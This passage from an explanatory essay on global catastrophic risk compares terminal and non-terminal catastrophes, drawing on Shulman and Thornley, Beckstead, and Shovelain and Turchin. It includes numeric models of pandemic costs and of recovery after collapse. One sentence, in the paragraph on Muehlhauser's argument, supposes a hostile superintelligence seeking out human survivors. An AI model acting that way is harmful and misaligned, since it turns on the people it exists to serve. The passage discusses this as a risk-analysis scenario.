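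The case for preventing smaller pandemics needs less guesswork. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the annual probability of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year. They estimate that such pandemics have occurred about once a century, so this reduction would prevent a fifth of them. The count rule works well here because pandemics of this size can recur and each one adds to the loss.

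If only people now alive matter, most of the value of preventing extinction comes from avoiding harms that a non-terminal catastrophe would also cause. Someone who thinks the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad would give extinction far more weight.

Shulman and Thornley think that in practice the two views would lead to similar reductions in existential risk, because so much worthwhile prevention remains undone. The views differ more over measures such as refuges to help civilisation recover, which would do little for most people alive today. A government that cared above all about future generations might build them at great expense. Shulman and Thornley object that voters would not accept this, and recommend that governments spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay.

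### Catastrophes that lead to worse ones

Non-terminal catastrophes can also matter to someone who cares only about the long-term future. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) argues that, for most dangers, events that kill hundreds of millions of people threaten humanity's long-term potential about as much as events that cause extinction directly. He considers AI a possible exception.

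He multiplies two probabilities, as Ord does when estimating the risk from collapse. A pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, so even a small chance that civilisation would never fully recover could add as much long-term risk as direct extinction does.

Beckstead has no precise estimate of that chance, although he thinks recovery is much more likely than not. He doubts that it is negligible, because nobody fully understands why science, technology and living standards have advanced so quickly in the last few centuries. Historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was inevitable. Joel Mokyr, one of those he interviewed, thought it had depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe. A catastrophe that destroyed such a culture might end progress even if many people survived.

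History provides little reassurance that modern progress would survive the loss of a large share of the world's population. The world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic each killed about 5% or less. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it happened before rapid progress began.

Even a temporary halt to progress could be dangerous. If a catastrophe killed many of the world's scientists and stopped progress for several centuries, existing weapons could still spread, so humanity might spend longer in a dangerous period. A dictatorship might also take over in the meantime and later use new technology to make itself permanent.

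The opposing view is that people are adaptable enough to recover from almost anything short of extinction. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that some people would survive most disasters in shelters with stored food and medicine. A hostile superintelligence is different because it could look for the survivors. But Muehlhauser's argument is mainly about whether enough people would survive, while Beckstead's concern is whether they would rebuild a civilisation with equally good prospects.

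### Catastrophes that might halt a greater danger

A non-terminal catastrophe might instead reduce terminal risk by stopping the development of something more dangerous. Shovelain and Turchin (2018) raise this possibility in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft about technologies that become cheaper and more powerful over time.

Shovelain and Turchin start with a fixed number of people or groups able to cause a global catastrophe. If there are 100 of them and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so each year, the total risk reaches about 10% after 100 years and 95% after 3,000. But cheaper technology could increase their number quickly. If the number doubles every two years, the risk reaches 10% after about 11 years and passes 95% after about 21. They call such a period a "dangerous decade".

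Smaller catastrophes will probably become possible earlier than larger ones. An early disaster might halt technological progress before anyone could cause extinction. However, if dangerous technology spread fast enough, many smaller disasters might happen at once and together amount to a global catastrophe.

Suppose humanity faces a 60% risk of extinction from future technology. A smaller catastrophe would carry a 10% chance of permanent collapse, which we treat as terminal, but if humanity recovered, the later risk would fall to 20%. The total terminal risk after the smaller catastrophe would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%, so preventing that catastrophe would raise terminal risk by 32 percentage points. But if civilisation rebuilt the same technology and faced the same 60% risk, the total would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%, so preventing the smaller catastrophe would lower terminal risk by four points.

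In this example, the catastrophe reduces terminal risk if it lowers the later danger from 60% to below about 56%. We therefore cannot assume that preventing a non-terminal catastrophe always makes extinction less likely. But we rarely know enough to predict that preventing one would make extinction more likely. Shovelain and Turchin's model leaves open whether civilisation would rebuild, and Beckstead gives reasons to expect a damaged civilisation to be more vulnerable.

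Even if a halt to technology would make humanity safer, a catastrophe would be a terrible way to achieve it. Shovelain and Turchin propose a global system that would license access to dangerous technology and enforce safety rules. Such a system would carry its own risks, including the permanent loss of freedom in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a strong world government. A narrower agreement to slow one dangerous technology might provide some of the same protection with much less harm than a catastrophe that kills millions or billions of people.
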